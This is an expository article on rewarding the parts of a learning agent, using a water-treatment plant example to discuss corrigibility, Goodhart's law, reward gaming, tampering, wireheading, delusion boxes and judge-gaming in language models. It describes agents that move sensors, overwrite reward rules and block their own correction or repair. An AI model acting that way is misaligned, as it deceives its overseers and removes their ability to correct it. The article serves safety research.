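# Rewarding the parts of a learning agent so that they stay accurate and correctable

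## What are the parts of a learning agent, and when is a part correctable?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. At each step, the agent receives some description of the current state of its surroundings and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and faces a new state. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. Nobody tells the agent which actions are right, so it has to find them by trial, and an action may lead to reward only many steps later. The reward defines the task, so it has to be chosen carefully. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook, gives the example of a chess program, which should earn reward for winning and not for capturing pieces, because otherwise it may learn to capture pieces even if it loses the game.

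A few lines of code can compute the reward in chess, because the rules determine who has won. Most work that people would like to hand to an agent has no such rules, so someone has to build a mechanism that observes the world, estimates its state and judges how good that state is. Every stage of this mechanism makes errors, and the agent can earn reward by exploiting them or by interfering with the mechanism, as well as by doing the job. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing unintended harm, have proposed several remedies. Some would reward the agent for keeping the mechanism in good order. Others would train the estimating parts for accuracy alone, remove whatever the agent could gain by interfering, or give the agent a goal under which it accepts correction. Comparing these remedies requires a common way of dividing the agent into parts.

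### Five parts and a water plant

A part, or subsystem, is a component of a learning agent with its own job. *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2018) divides the agent's work into five jobs and represents each with a named character. This division is convenient even for readers who reject the proposals Hoang built on it.

Take an agent that runs a water-treatment plant, setting chemical doses and the flow through the filters. Its first part is data collection, done by sensors that measure contamination in the outlet pipe. The second, the world model, uses the readings to estimate the state of the world, here the water quality. The third, the evaluator, scores how desirable that estimated state is. The fourth, the reward rule, is the formula that turns the outputs of the others into a reward. The fifth, the planner, receives the reward and chooses the actions. In Hoang's scheme,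 the planner is the dangerous part because it alone acts on the world without constraint, but the other four determine what it learns to do.

The world model has the hardest of the estimating jobs, since sensors are noisy and sometimes fail. Hoang recommends that it keep several accounts of the world in play, each with a probability, and revise them by Bayes' rule:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

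Here T is a candidate account of the world and D is the data. The rule gives more weight to accounts under which the data are likely, and one of the accounts may be that somebody has falsified the data.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the water leaving the plant is contaminated one hour in ten, and the sensor reads "clean" for 95 per cent of safe water and 20 per cent of contaminated water. After a "clean" reading, the world model puts the chance of contamination at (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9), or about 2.3 per cent. The evaluator gives 100 points to safe water and none to contaminated water, so the estimated state scores 97.7. The reward rule subtracts 5 points for the cost of chemicals and gives the planner a reward of 92.7.

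That reward depends on the water only through the sensor, the error rates stored in the world model and the evaluator's points. Suppose the sensor fouls and reads "clean" for 60 per cent of contaminated water, while the world model still uses the old figure of 20 per cent. After a "clean" reading, the true chance of contamination is about 6.6 per cent, nearly three times the estimate based on the old figure, but the planner still receives 92.7.

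The five parts are best understood as five jobs, because few real systems have a separate piece of software for each. Hoang himself expects that merging the world model and the evaluator would often be more efficient, and some agents have no separate world model. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, can do several of the jobs with one neural network. In an experiment in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026), a single model wrote an answer and then graded it in a second step. The same network did both the planner's job and the evaluator's, and each training update drew on both steps. An engineer cannot remove the evaluator from such a system and install another.

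Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside the agent. A robot's sensors therefore belong to the environment. So does the computation of the reward, even when it happens inside the robot's casing, because the reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. This is a sensible convention for posing a learning problem, but nothing in the hardware enforces it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, and that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could reach it.

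In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) start from the fact that an agent in the real world is made of the same kind of stuff as its surroundings, and that its parts can be modified and can conflict. They use "subsystem alignment" for the problem of making a unified agent whose parts do not work against each other or against the agent as a whole.

### What it means for a part to be correctable

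Programmers are unlikely to specify a complicated goal correctly the first time, so they will want to change an agent after they have built it. But a capable agent will usually have an incentive to stop them. Suppose an agent chooses the actions it expects to do best by some measure U, and its programmers realise they should have given it a different measure, U*. If they make the change, the agent will pursue U* from then on, which will usually lead to a poor outcome by U. Learning that its programmers had meant U* all along does not remove the agent's incentive to prevent the change, because it still compares its options by U.

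Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave a name to the property that such an agent lacks. An agent is corrigible, in their definition, if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set out four minimum requirements:

1. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them.
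3. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage.
4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

These requirements apply to whole agents. A machine that only held still while someone worked on it would meet the first two, but not the third, which is upkeep.

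The idea also applies, with some adjustment, to a single part. A part is corrigible, or correctable, when people can see its errors, when they can change or replace it, and when no other part gains by preventing them from doing so. At the water plant, engineers might check the world model's estimates against laboratory samples. If the estimates are inaccurate, they retrain or replace the model. This is ordinary maintenance, and much ordinary software meets the first two conditions.

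The third condition is the difficult one, and we can't check it by looking at the part alone. In the example of the fouled sensor, the world model only computes a probability and has no incentives of its own. But its error makes the planner's performance look better than it is, and the planner's reward would fall if the engineers discovered how often contaminated water was getting through. If the planner could delay the laboratory samples, or get the engineers to take them when the water was likely to be clean, it would gain by doing so. The planner's incentive would then keep the world model from being correctable.

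Three properties are easily confused: a part being accurate, a part being correctable, and the whole agent accepting shutdown. The last is the narrowest. Soares and colleagues studied shutdown as a small model of the general problem, calling it "a brute form of correction". They wanted an agent with no incentive either to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed or to cause it to be pressed. An agent might meet that standard and still be hard to repair. For example, it could stop as soon as an operator pressed the button, but keep the laboratory samples from the engineers whenever nobody pressed it.

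A part can also be correctable without being accurate, like a crude world model that engineers can inspect and replace. The opposite case, a part that is accurate but not correctable, is less obvious. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with an agent whose reward depends on its own estimate of the state of the world. The agent plans on the assumption that its later actions will follow whatever world model it has by then. Different world models can represent the same estimate differently. One might represent 90 per cent confidence that the water is safe as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9).

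Suppose the plant's present model uses the first format and is perfectly accurate, and the engineers want to replace it with a model that uses the second. If the evaluator stays the same, it will interpret the new model's figures backwards, and the planner will then try to contaminate the water. The present model and evaluator would rate that outcome as terrible, so the planner may gain by blocking the replacement. The present model is therefore accurate but not correctable, at least until someone changes the evaluator to match the new format.

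The planner may be right to block a botched upgrade like this one, but the incentive does not depend on the upgrade being botched. It arises whenever a new world model would lead the agent's later actions away from what the present model favours, and that is often the reason for installing the new one. The result is only that an agent may have this incentive, because Everitt and colleagues argue from diagrams of cause and effect, which can rule an incentive out but cannot establish that a particular agent has it.

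### Goodhart's law, gaming, tampering and wireheading

Four terms describe how a reward can diverge from the outcome it stands for. One is Goodhart's law, which comes from economics. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that these regularities can be real but depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. A policy relying on them may change those conditions.

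Other writers have since extended Goodhart's law well beyond economic policy. Its general form is that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop doing so once someone optimises it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the failure as one of degree, in which people use a metric that can improve a system so much that further optimisation does nothing or does harm. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office-cleaning robot. The amount of bleach it uses might ordinarily be a fair guide to how much cleaning it has done, but once bleach use determines its reward, the robot may use more than it needs or pour bleach down the drain.

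Pouring bleach down the drain is an example of gaming, which means exploiting an error in a measure without altering the measure. The meter that records the bleach works as its makers intended. At the water plant, the sensor might respond to bacteria but not to dissolved lead. A planner would be gaming the sensor if it learned to kill the bacteria cheaply with a treatment that leached lead from the pipes.

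Tampering means changing the process that produces the reward: the sensors, the world model, the evaluator or the reward rule. The planner would be tampering if it ran clean tap water over the sensor, or if it overwrote the reward rule to give 100 points every hour. Designers often train an evaluator on human ratings, so the planner could also tamper with the evaluator indirectly by influencing the operators' ratings. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite-navigation receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

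Gaming and tampering can usually be told apart by asking whether the agent changed anything in the chain from sensor to reward, but some cases are unclear. Everitt and colleagues treat false inputs as a kind of tampering, but also call them "a specific variety of gaming", because the agent gets reward from the false input without changing the reward function. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera records, and nobody would call that tampering, but a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and shuts its eyes is harder to classify. Everitt and colleagues ask whether the change goes beyond the range of variation that the designers intended, so the answer depends on the designers' intentions as well as on what the agent did.

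The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Africa and Ting make this point using "reward hacking", a broader term for earning reward in unintended ways. Designers can choose a better measure when an agent exploits a badly chosen one, but this helps little when the agent controls the measuring. They then need a structure in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

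Wireheading is tampering that yields high reward without the outcome the reward was meant to track. The word goes back to an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a review of later work, recounts that Olds noticed a rat returning repeatedly to the spot in an open field where it had received electrical stimulation deep in its brain. The experimenters quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, which it did energetically and persistently. X-ray images suggested that the tip of the electrode lay in or near the septal area, though nobody verified the position definitively. *Dopamine and Beyond*, another review, reports that rats in such experiments will pursue the stimulation in preference to food and water. A rat's reward system normally responds to things like food, but the electrode produced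 that response without any food.

The comparison with artificial agents is imperfect, because the experimenters implanted the electrode and the rat only had to use it, while an agent at the water plant would have to find a way to reach the reward rule on its own. Also, not all tampering is wireheading. Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering when an agent prevents its designers from updating its reward function. That agent may go on treating the water exactly as its old evaluator prescribes. Its reward still tracks something in the world, but the designers can no longer change what it tracks.

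## Why not reward the agent for how good the world looks to it?

The simplest reward rule pays the planner the evaluator's expected score over the states that the world model considers likely:

R = Σ P(s | D) × V(s)

Here s ranges over the possible states of the world, P(s | D) is the probability that the world model assigns to s given the data D, and V(s) is the evaluator's score for s. The water plant's estimated score of 97.7 was a sum of this kind over two states, safe water and contaminated water.

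A planner rewarded for how good the world looks to it can gain from a wrong forecast. Its reward rises whenever its world model's probabilities shift towards states that score well, whether or not the world has changed. The rule looks sensible because, in decision theory, a person who is unsure of the facts should also weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability. But someone using that arithmetic to decide whether to carry an umbrella gains nothing from a forecast that is wrongly sunny.

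Hoang mentions this rule but calls it "probably a bad idea". He expects the planner to know, or eventually guess, how the rule computes its reward. The planner could then tamper with the parts that the rule relies on.

### Three ways to run the water plant

Suppose the planner has three options. It can treat the water fully. It can treat only the contaminants the sensors detect, which produces the same readings and costs less. Or it can move the sensor from the outlet pipe to a tank of clean water. The scores below are invented, run from 0 to 10, and include costs.

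| Option | True score | Estimated score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Selective treatment | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Moving the sensor | 2 | 10 | 8 |

Selective treatment is gaming, and moving the sensor is tampering. The simple rule ranks the three options in reverse order of merit, so a planner that maximises its reward moves the sensor and gets a true score of 2, whereas choosing an option at random would average 5.

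The planner at the plant chooses badly because, as the options get worse, the world model's error grows faster than the true score falls. Each step down the table loses 3 points of true score and adds 4 points of error. If the world model instead overrated every option by 2 points, the planner would still choose full treatment. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about a reward that differs from the true one by a constant. Such a reward ranks everything correctly, so using it to choose the best of many samples does no systematic harm.

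A random planner can do better than a skilled one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a general result of this kind for rewards that depend only on outcomes. They compare a highly capable agent that maximises an imperfect reward with one whose behaviour reflects no knowledge of the world or of its designer's wishes, such as a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there. Under their conditions, the ignorant agent is harmless, but the capable one ends in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good outcomes in their model.

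Under those conditions, maximising a reward unrelated to human wishes would almost always leave the world far worse than doing nothing useful. Someone who doubts that has less reason to accept the conclusion. The water plant example doesn't rely on this assumption, because one badly overrated option is enough to mislead the planner.

### When does a high score stop being good news?

Goodhart's law, as people usually quote it, gives no indication of when a measure will fail or how badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, answer both questions for a very simple model:

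measure = goal + discrepancy

El-Mhamdi and Hoang imagine a large set of options, such as strategic plans, research papers or settings of a neural network. Each option has a true score (the goal), a computable score (the measure) and a difference between the two (the discrepancy). Optimising means keeping only the options with the highest measures, say the top 10 per cent or the top 1 per cent. They then ask how closely the goal and the measure correlate among the remaining options.

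If that correlation falls to about zero, they call this a weak Goodhart's law, and selecting harder by the measure no longer helps. If it turns negative, they call this a strong Goodhart's law. Among options that rate highly on the measure, those with the highest ratings then tend to have lower true scores, so selecting harder does harm.

Most of the paper assumes that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, so you can't infer anything about the error in an option's score from how good the option is. The outcome then depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), they become rare very quickly. In a power-law distribution, the chance of an error larger than x falls only as a power of x. Doubling x divides the chance by the same factor however large x is, so huge errors are uncommon but never negligible.

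An example shows why this matters. Suppose true scores lie between 0 and 1, and an option is selected only if its measure is at least 4. An option with a true score of 1 then needs an error of at least 3, and an option with a true score of 0 needs an error of at least 4. If errors follow a power law, the expected excess over the minimum is proportional to the minimum. For instance, if the probability density falls as the fifth power of the error, errors of at least 3 average 4, and errors of at least 4 average about 5.33. Selected options with a true score of 1 therefore have an average measure of 5, while those with a true score of 0 average about 5.33, so the correlation between measure and true score is negative among the selected options.

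Exponentially distributed errors are the boundary case. The expected amount by which an error exceeds the minimum is the same whatever the minimum is, so beyond a certain point the measure carries no information about the goal, and harder selection neither helps nor harms. With normally distributed errors, this expected excess shrinks as the minimum rises, so better options still score slightly higher on average.

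Normally distributed errors are nearly harmless. When the goal and the discrepancy are independent and both normal, the correlation among the top options falls to zero, but extremely slowly, and the true score keeps rising. If ρ is the correlation between goal and measure over all the options, each extra point of measure brings an average of ρ² extra points of goal. With a correlation of 0.9, that is 0.81 points, however high the measure already is. Anyone who took the measure at face value would get about a fifth less than they expected, but picking the top option would still be their best choice.

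Power-law errors do harm only if their tail is thicker than the goal's. If it is sufficiently thicker, an extremely high measure usually comes from a huge error. But if the goal also follows a power law and has the thicker tail, options with extremely high measures are usually extremely good, and the correlation between the measure and the goal among top scores approaches 1.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from the power-law case. Nobody should select a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1). The figures are sobering:

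| Correlation between goal and measure | Smallest fraction to select |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | top 49% |
| 0.99 | top 14% |
| 0.99995 | top 1% |

By this rule, a measure with a correlation of 0.9, which most fields would consider excellent, can do little more than rule out the worse half of the options. A planner in training is far more selective, because it settles on one way of behaving out of an enormous number.

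The rule is a heuristic and can be much too cautious. For normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a different rough limit, exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is the variance of the discrepancy divided by the variance of the goal. At a correlation of 0.99, this limit allows selecting about one option in 50 billion. Even with power-law errors, harm can begin well past the rule's limit. In one of their examples, the goal also follows a power law, with a thinner tail than the discrepancy. The rule would stop at one option in 256, but harm began only at about one in four million.

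### What the assumption of independence leaves out

If the errors are independent of the goal, options selected for scoring above a threshold must also be at least as good, on average, as options picked at random. A better option needs a smaller error to reach the threshold, so it is at least as likely to reach it as a worse option. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang combine a bounded goal with power-law errors, the average true score first rises as selection gets stronger and then drops sharply, but only back to its starting level.

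At the water plant, by contrast, the maximising planner scored 2 while the random planner averaged 5, a result that independent errors could not produce. The maximising planner did worse because the worst option also had the largest error. This is to be expected with tampering, because an agent that moves the sensor both neglects the water and hides the neglect.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop the assumption in a deliberately extreme case. The measure's errors average zero and have the same variance for every option, but worse options have errors with thicker tails. As selection by the measure becomes stricter, the expected true score falls without limit. Checking only the average and variance of the errors would not reveal this problem.

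El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommendation algorithm whose users grow attached to whatever they have already watched. The measure underestimates how strongly this happens. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version achieved a true score of 56,539, but the version that scored highest on the measure achieved a true score of only 986, less than 2 per cent of that. The simulation is only a toy, and they do not present it as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show a feedback loop in which the algorithm changes the people whose reactions determine its score.

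Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. They find that when the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the true score keeps rising with the measure as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy. They call this case benign because the goal does not suffer, even though the correlation among top options still vanishes. The water plant does not meet their condition, since across its three options the true score has a variance of 6 and the error a variance of about 10.7. Each extra estimated point there comes with a loss of 3 true points.

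With heavy tails, the earlier conclusion about which errors are more dangerous can fail if the error and the true score are dependent. In another of their examples, large errors tend to accompany low true scores, and strict selection drives the true score to its minimum of zero. The score falls faster when the error has a thinner tail, so a designer who knew only that large errors were rare could draw the wrong conclusion.

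### What happens to learned evaluators

Much of the evidence on over-optimised evaluators comes from language models. Developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is the evaluator here, and its errors are the discrepancy in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's equation.

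Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, investigated whether these errors have thick tails. They scored thousands of sampled texts with two open-source reward models and also searched for text with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked thin-tailed, with one ambiguous case. This suggests that the errors are thin-tailed but doesn't establish it, because the researchers could observe only the scores, not the true quality of the texts. Their reassuring theorem also requires the errors to be independent of quality, which they say seems not to hold in practice.

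As a safeguard, developers usually penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. This works poorly when errors in the reward have a thick tail. A model could behave normally almost all the time but very rarely produce an answer with an extremely high reward. If that reward is t and the model earns it with probability c/t, it adds about c to the average reward. As t grows, the answer becomes rarer, and with a thick tail the penalty shrinks towards zero. This holds for any c, so the average reward can be arbitrarily high while the answers are no better than before.

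Experiments show that reward models mislead even when nobody has found thick tails. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer medical questions. A cheap language model judged each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria it marked as met. Every 20 training steps, the cheap judge and a stronger judge that played no part in the training both graded answers to a separate set of questions.

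Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In a parallel run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

The stronger judge can be wrong too, so the size of the gap means little by itself. But as Yang and colleagues argue, a fixed bias would only shift the judge's curve up or down, and could not make one curve fall while the other rose. They concede that the test cannot rule out a stronger judge whose errors change with the model's answers. Their other evidence, including a drift towards uniform, template-like answers, points to gaming. One shortcut they describe is to open every answer with a bulleted summary, which satisfies a criterion such as "well-organized" whatever the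 answer contains.

The true reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reviews work on methods that pick among a model's finished answers, where the true reward may also improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the answers that optimisation favours. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly concludes that the results depend on how accurate the reward model is among the best answers, and that its overall accuracy is a poorer guide. Accuracy also changes during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares reward models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. They performed about equally well at first, but the smaller one lost accuracy substantially faster as a language model trained against it.

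Collecting more human judgements helps with this problem surprisingly slowly, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. A comparison gives information only about the two answers in it. With n comparisons, the data cover at most 2n answers, so even a perfect reading of the data can only find the best of those. If true quality is normally distributed, the best of 2n random answers beats the average by an amount that grows only as the square root of the logarithm of n. If the gain followed this formula exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, or 500 times as much data, would increase it by only about 40 per cent.

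They tested the prediction with a large reward model standing in for human preferences, and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then generated up to 8,192 answers to each question, kept the one that the small model rated highest, and recorded the largest true gain each small model could achieve. The formula fitted very well, and far better than growth in proportion to the data or to its square root. For the smallest reward models, growth with the plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

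The same analysis implies that a developer should limit optimisation to a KL divergence that grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimising further cannot raise the best achievable gain, and it risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The analysis assumes that true rewards are normally distributed and independent across answers, which is a mild case by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's standards. Aouad and colleagues leave other distributions and tests with real human preferences to future work.

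*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats exploiting a learned simulator and exploiting a learned reward model as the same problem, in which an agent optimises an imperfect model of reality. The water plant's world model is a learned simulator, so a planner can exploit its errors just as it can exploit the evaluator's.

### An agent that can change what it observes

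In all these experiments, the language model could earn reward only by writing answers. It had no access to the judge's code or to the file that recorded the scores. An agent in the physical world has more options. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies the extreme case, an agent that can control its own inputs completely.

A delusion box is a hypothetical device that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which at first changes nothing, but the agent can reprogram it as part of any action. The question is whether an intelligent agent would do so.

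Consider an agent that maximises a reward between 0 and 1, where the reward arrives as part of what the agent observes. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 for ever. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of such a box, and let r be the average reward it would expect from honest work if there is one. Using the box is then worth at least P. Honest work is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), because even if there is no box, it cannot earn more than 1. Using the box is better as soon as

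P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that expects honest work to earn 0.8 will therefore use the box once it is about 83 per cent sure that the box exists, and perhaps sooner, since the calculation favours honest work. The agent is reasoning correctly, because the box does give it more of what it maximises.

Giving the agent a goal in place of a reward does not avoid this, because the agent still judges success from its observations. Ring and Orseau's second agent receives a utility of 1 when it achieves its goal, and the value of success halves with every step of delay. Suppose the goal is three clean readings in a row from the water plant's sensor, and honest work would achieve it in ten steps. The agent can instead program the box to show it clean readings for the next three steps. By Ring and Orseau's formula, it will do so once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2^(3−10), or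 1 in 128. The goal-seeking agent needs far less confidence that the box exists than the reward-seeking one does, because the box also saves it time.

The reward-seeking agent needs to falsify only its reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else, whereas the goal-seeking agent has to replace its observations and so loses accurate information about the world. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent rewarded for correct predictions would also use the box, but that a knowledge-seeking agent would not consistently do so.

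These agents are idealisations with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau argue for most of their claims rather than proving them formally. The agents also start with a box that is easy to program, much as Olds and Milner's rats started with an electrode in place. The argument shows what an agent has an incentive to do once it has a device like this.

The incentive also gives such an agent a strong reason to resist people who try to repair it. Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best possible reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. The box gives it the maximum reward at every step, so it can lose reward only by losing its code.

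### Can an agent learn which rewards to distrust?

Perhaps a cleverer agent could treat its reward as evidence about how well it is doing, and learn to ignore the parts of the world where that evidence is false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) sets out a model to test this idea. Every state of the world has a true reward, which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward, which is all the agent receives. A corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one, and may differ from state to state. It might change nothing in most states, but in the state where the water plant's sensor sits in a clean tank, it turns a true reward of 2 into an observed reward of 10.

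The model covers gaming as well as tampering. One of its examples is a boat-racing program that earned points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. Another is a household robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows exactly what its world is like. Their first theorem shows that if any true reward function and any pattern of corruption are possible, no learning method can bring its worst-case regret below half the greatest regret that any agent could suffer.

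The household robot, for example, might suspect that the reward in the shower is false and go off to bake cakes. But the reward for baking cakes could be the corrupt one, and its designers could want it in the shower. The robot can't tell which is true, because every history of observed rewards is consistent with both possibilities. Everitt and colleagues regard the theorem as unsurprising, since observed and true reward have no connection without some restriction on corruption. The theorem is useful because it shows that some assumption is unavoidable.

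The analysis assumes that the designers can guarantee the rewards in certain safe states, such as a laboratory, and that at most a known number q of the other states are corrupt. It rejects the more obvious assumption, that observed rewards are never far from true ones, because its examples all violate it. In them, a corrupt state can have a high observed reward and a true reward of zero. To make the task easier still, the analysis also assumes that the agent can never get trapped, can stay in any state, and has plenty of states with high true reward to choose from.

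Even with this, both of the agents examined can do badly. The first maximises observed reward, so it goes to a corrupt state if that state has the highest reading. The second tries to maximise true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence, but in the worst case it loses just as much. It cannot tell corrupt states from sound ones, so it picks the reading that seems the best sign of high true reward, then goes to a state with that reading and stays there. If the state is corrupt, the agent never finds out. In a world of 100 states, either agent's regret can approach 0.99 per step, where 1 is the maximum.

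In a small experiment, a standard learning algorithm moved around a grid that contained some tiles with a true reward of 0.9 and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, its observed reward averaged 0.924, so the training would have looked successful judging by the observed reward alone, but its true reward averaged 0.0092.

Everitt and colleagues identify two further assumptions under which an agent can avoid this problem. The first is that the agent can cross-check rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it cannot check a corrupt reading against others. If it can learn about each state from at least one safe state or from more than 2q different states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states, it can find the true rewards by trusting the safe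 state or taking a majority vote. The second assumption is that good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, so an agent that picks at random among high-scoring states will usually be safe. Designers have to make one of these assumptions true, and the agent cannot confirm from its rewards that they have succeeded.

### What better estimates can fix

Better estimation fixes some of these failures. *Robust Delegation*, a chapter of Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, gives an example. Suppose true scores vary by about 1 point around zero, and every reading is exactly 10 points too high or too low, with equal chance. Choosing the highest reading then mostly means choosing an upward error. But someone who knows how the errors arise can infer that a reading of 10.5 almost certainly comes from a true score of 0.5, and a reading of −9 from a true score of 1. Ranking the options by these corrected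 estimates removes nearly all the noise.

Better parts similarly reduce gaming. If the engineers at the water plant install a detector for the contaminants that the old sensor missed, the estimated score of selective treatment falls from 9 to its true value of 5, and full treatment scores higher. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured a similar improvement in language models. Of the criteria that a model had newly learned to satisfy according to its training judge, they measured the share that three stronger judges all judged unmet. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with a strong one.

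Even with the strong judge, other judges grading without the list of criteria preferred the model's answers from before training. Training had made the answers more complete, which the criteria rewarded, but less accurate and less concise. A better judge applies the criteria more faithfully, but it cannot supply criteria missing from the list.

Tampering is harder to fix this way. The new detector at the water plant doesn't help if the planner moves it to the clean tank along with the old sensor, since it will find nothing there either. That option still has an estimated score of 10. By closing off the gaming, the engineers have increased tampering's lead over the next best option from 1 point to 2.

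A better world model could help if it allowed for the possibility that somebody had moved the sensors. The estimated score of that option would then be 10 × (1 − p) + 2 × p, where p is the probability the world model gives to the move. Once p exceeds one quarter, the estimate drops below 8 and full treatment scores higher. Better estimates can therefore help against tampering, but only against the kinds that the world model can recognise, and the planner's reward is highest for the kinds it cannot. *Robust Delegation* similarly questions whether any set of prior beliefs can anticipate the problems with a proposal that someone has optimised to look good by those very beliefs.

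The planner may also be able to alter the world model or the reward rule. An accurate world model doesn't protect against this, because an overwritten reward rule need not use the world model's estimates.

Learning more can even make the problem worse. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent uses the delusion box once it is sure enough that the box exists, and it becomes surer by learning more about its surroundings. If the planner at the water plant uses the world model to choose its actions, a more accurate model will also better predict what would happen if the planner moved the sensor.

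## Can the agent be paid to keep its own parts accurate?

When the engineers at the water plant installed a detector for the contaminants that the old sensor missed, gaming the sensor no longer increased the planner's reward. But the engineers had to notice the blind spot first, and the planner had no reason to point it out. A rule that rewarded the planner for having accurate sensors, an accurate world model and an accurate evaluator might give it one. The planner would then look for blind spots itself, and it may be better placed to find them than the engineers.

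Rewarding an agent for keeping its own parts accurate is the central proposal of Hoang's roadmap, which he first posted in 2018 as *A Roadmap for the Value-Loading Problem* and revised in 2020. The value-loading problem is how to build moral values into an AI agent so that they hold up in a complicated world. Hoang wants rewards that lead an agent to maintain and upgrade the system that rewards it, which he calls "programmed corrigibility". He doesn't claim to have found such rewards, and warns that the roadmap is "full of gaps and false good ideas".

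### From Erin to Alice

Hoang names the five parts Erin (data collection), Dave (the world model), Charlie (the evaluator), Bob (the reward rule) and Alice (the planner). The Robustly Beneficial Wiki, which Hoang and his colleagues write, calls the scheme the ABCDE roadmap.

Hoang has in mind an agent far more influential than the controller of a water plant. His usual example is YouTube's recommendation algorithm, and he expects such an agent to act mostly by sending messages over the internet. It would have to collect data on a good part of human life. Hoang suggests, for example, combining satellite images with machine learning to estimate poverty and crop yields, and using cryptography to store the data reliably. He warns that collecting so much data could invade people's privacy.

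Many people would profit from misleading such an influential agent, so the world model should compare its sources, as a good journalist does. It outputs a report on all the likely states of the world, which might run to billions of pages. Hoang leaves open what language the report should be in. People could check a report they could read, but producing one might take too many resources.

The evaluator then scores every state in the report. Because the true state is uncertain, the evaluator should pass on a spread of possible scores rather than a single number, and the reward rule will need that spread. Hoang would have the evaluator learn its scores from people. One method he considers is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain people's choices. Since people disagree about what is desirable, he also considers majority judgment, a voting method that usually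 gives each option the median of its grades. He asks only that the scores be good enough to avoid catastrophe, not that they be ideal.

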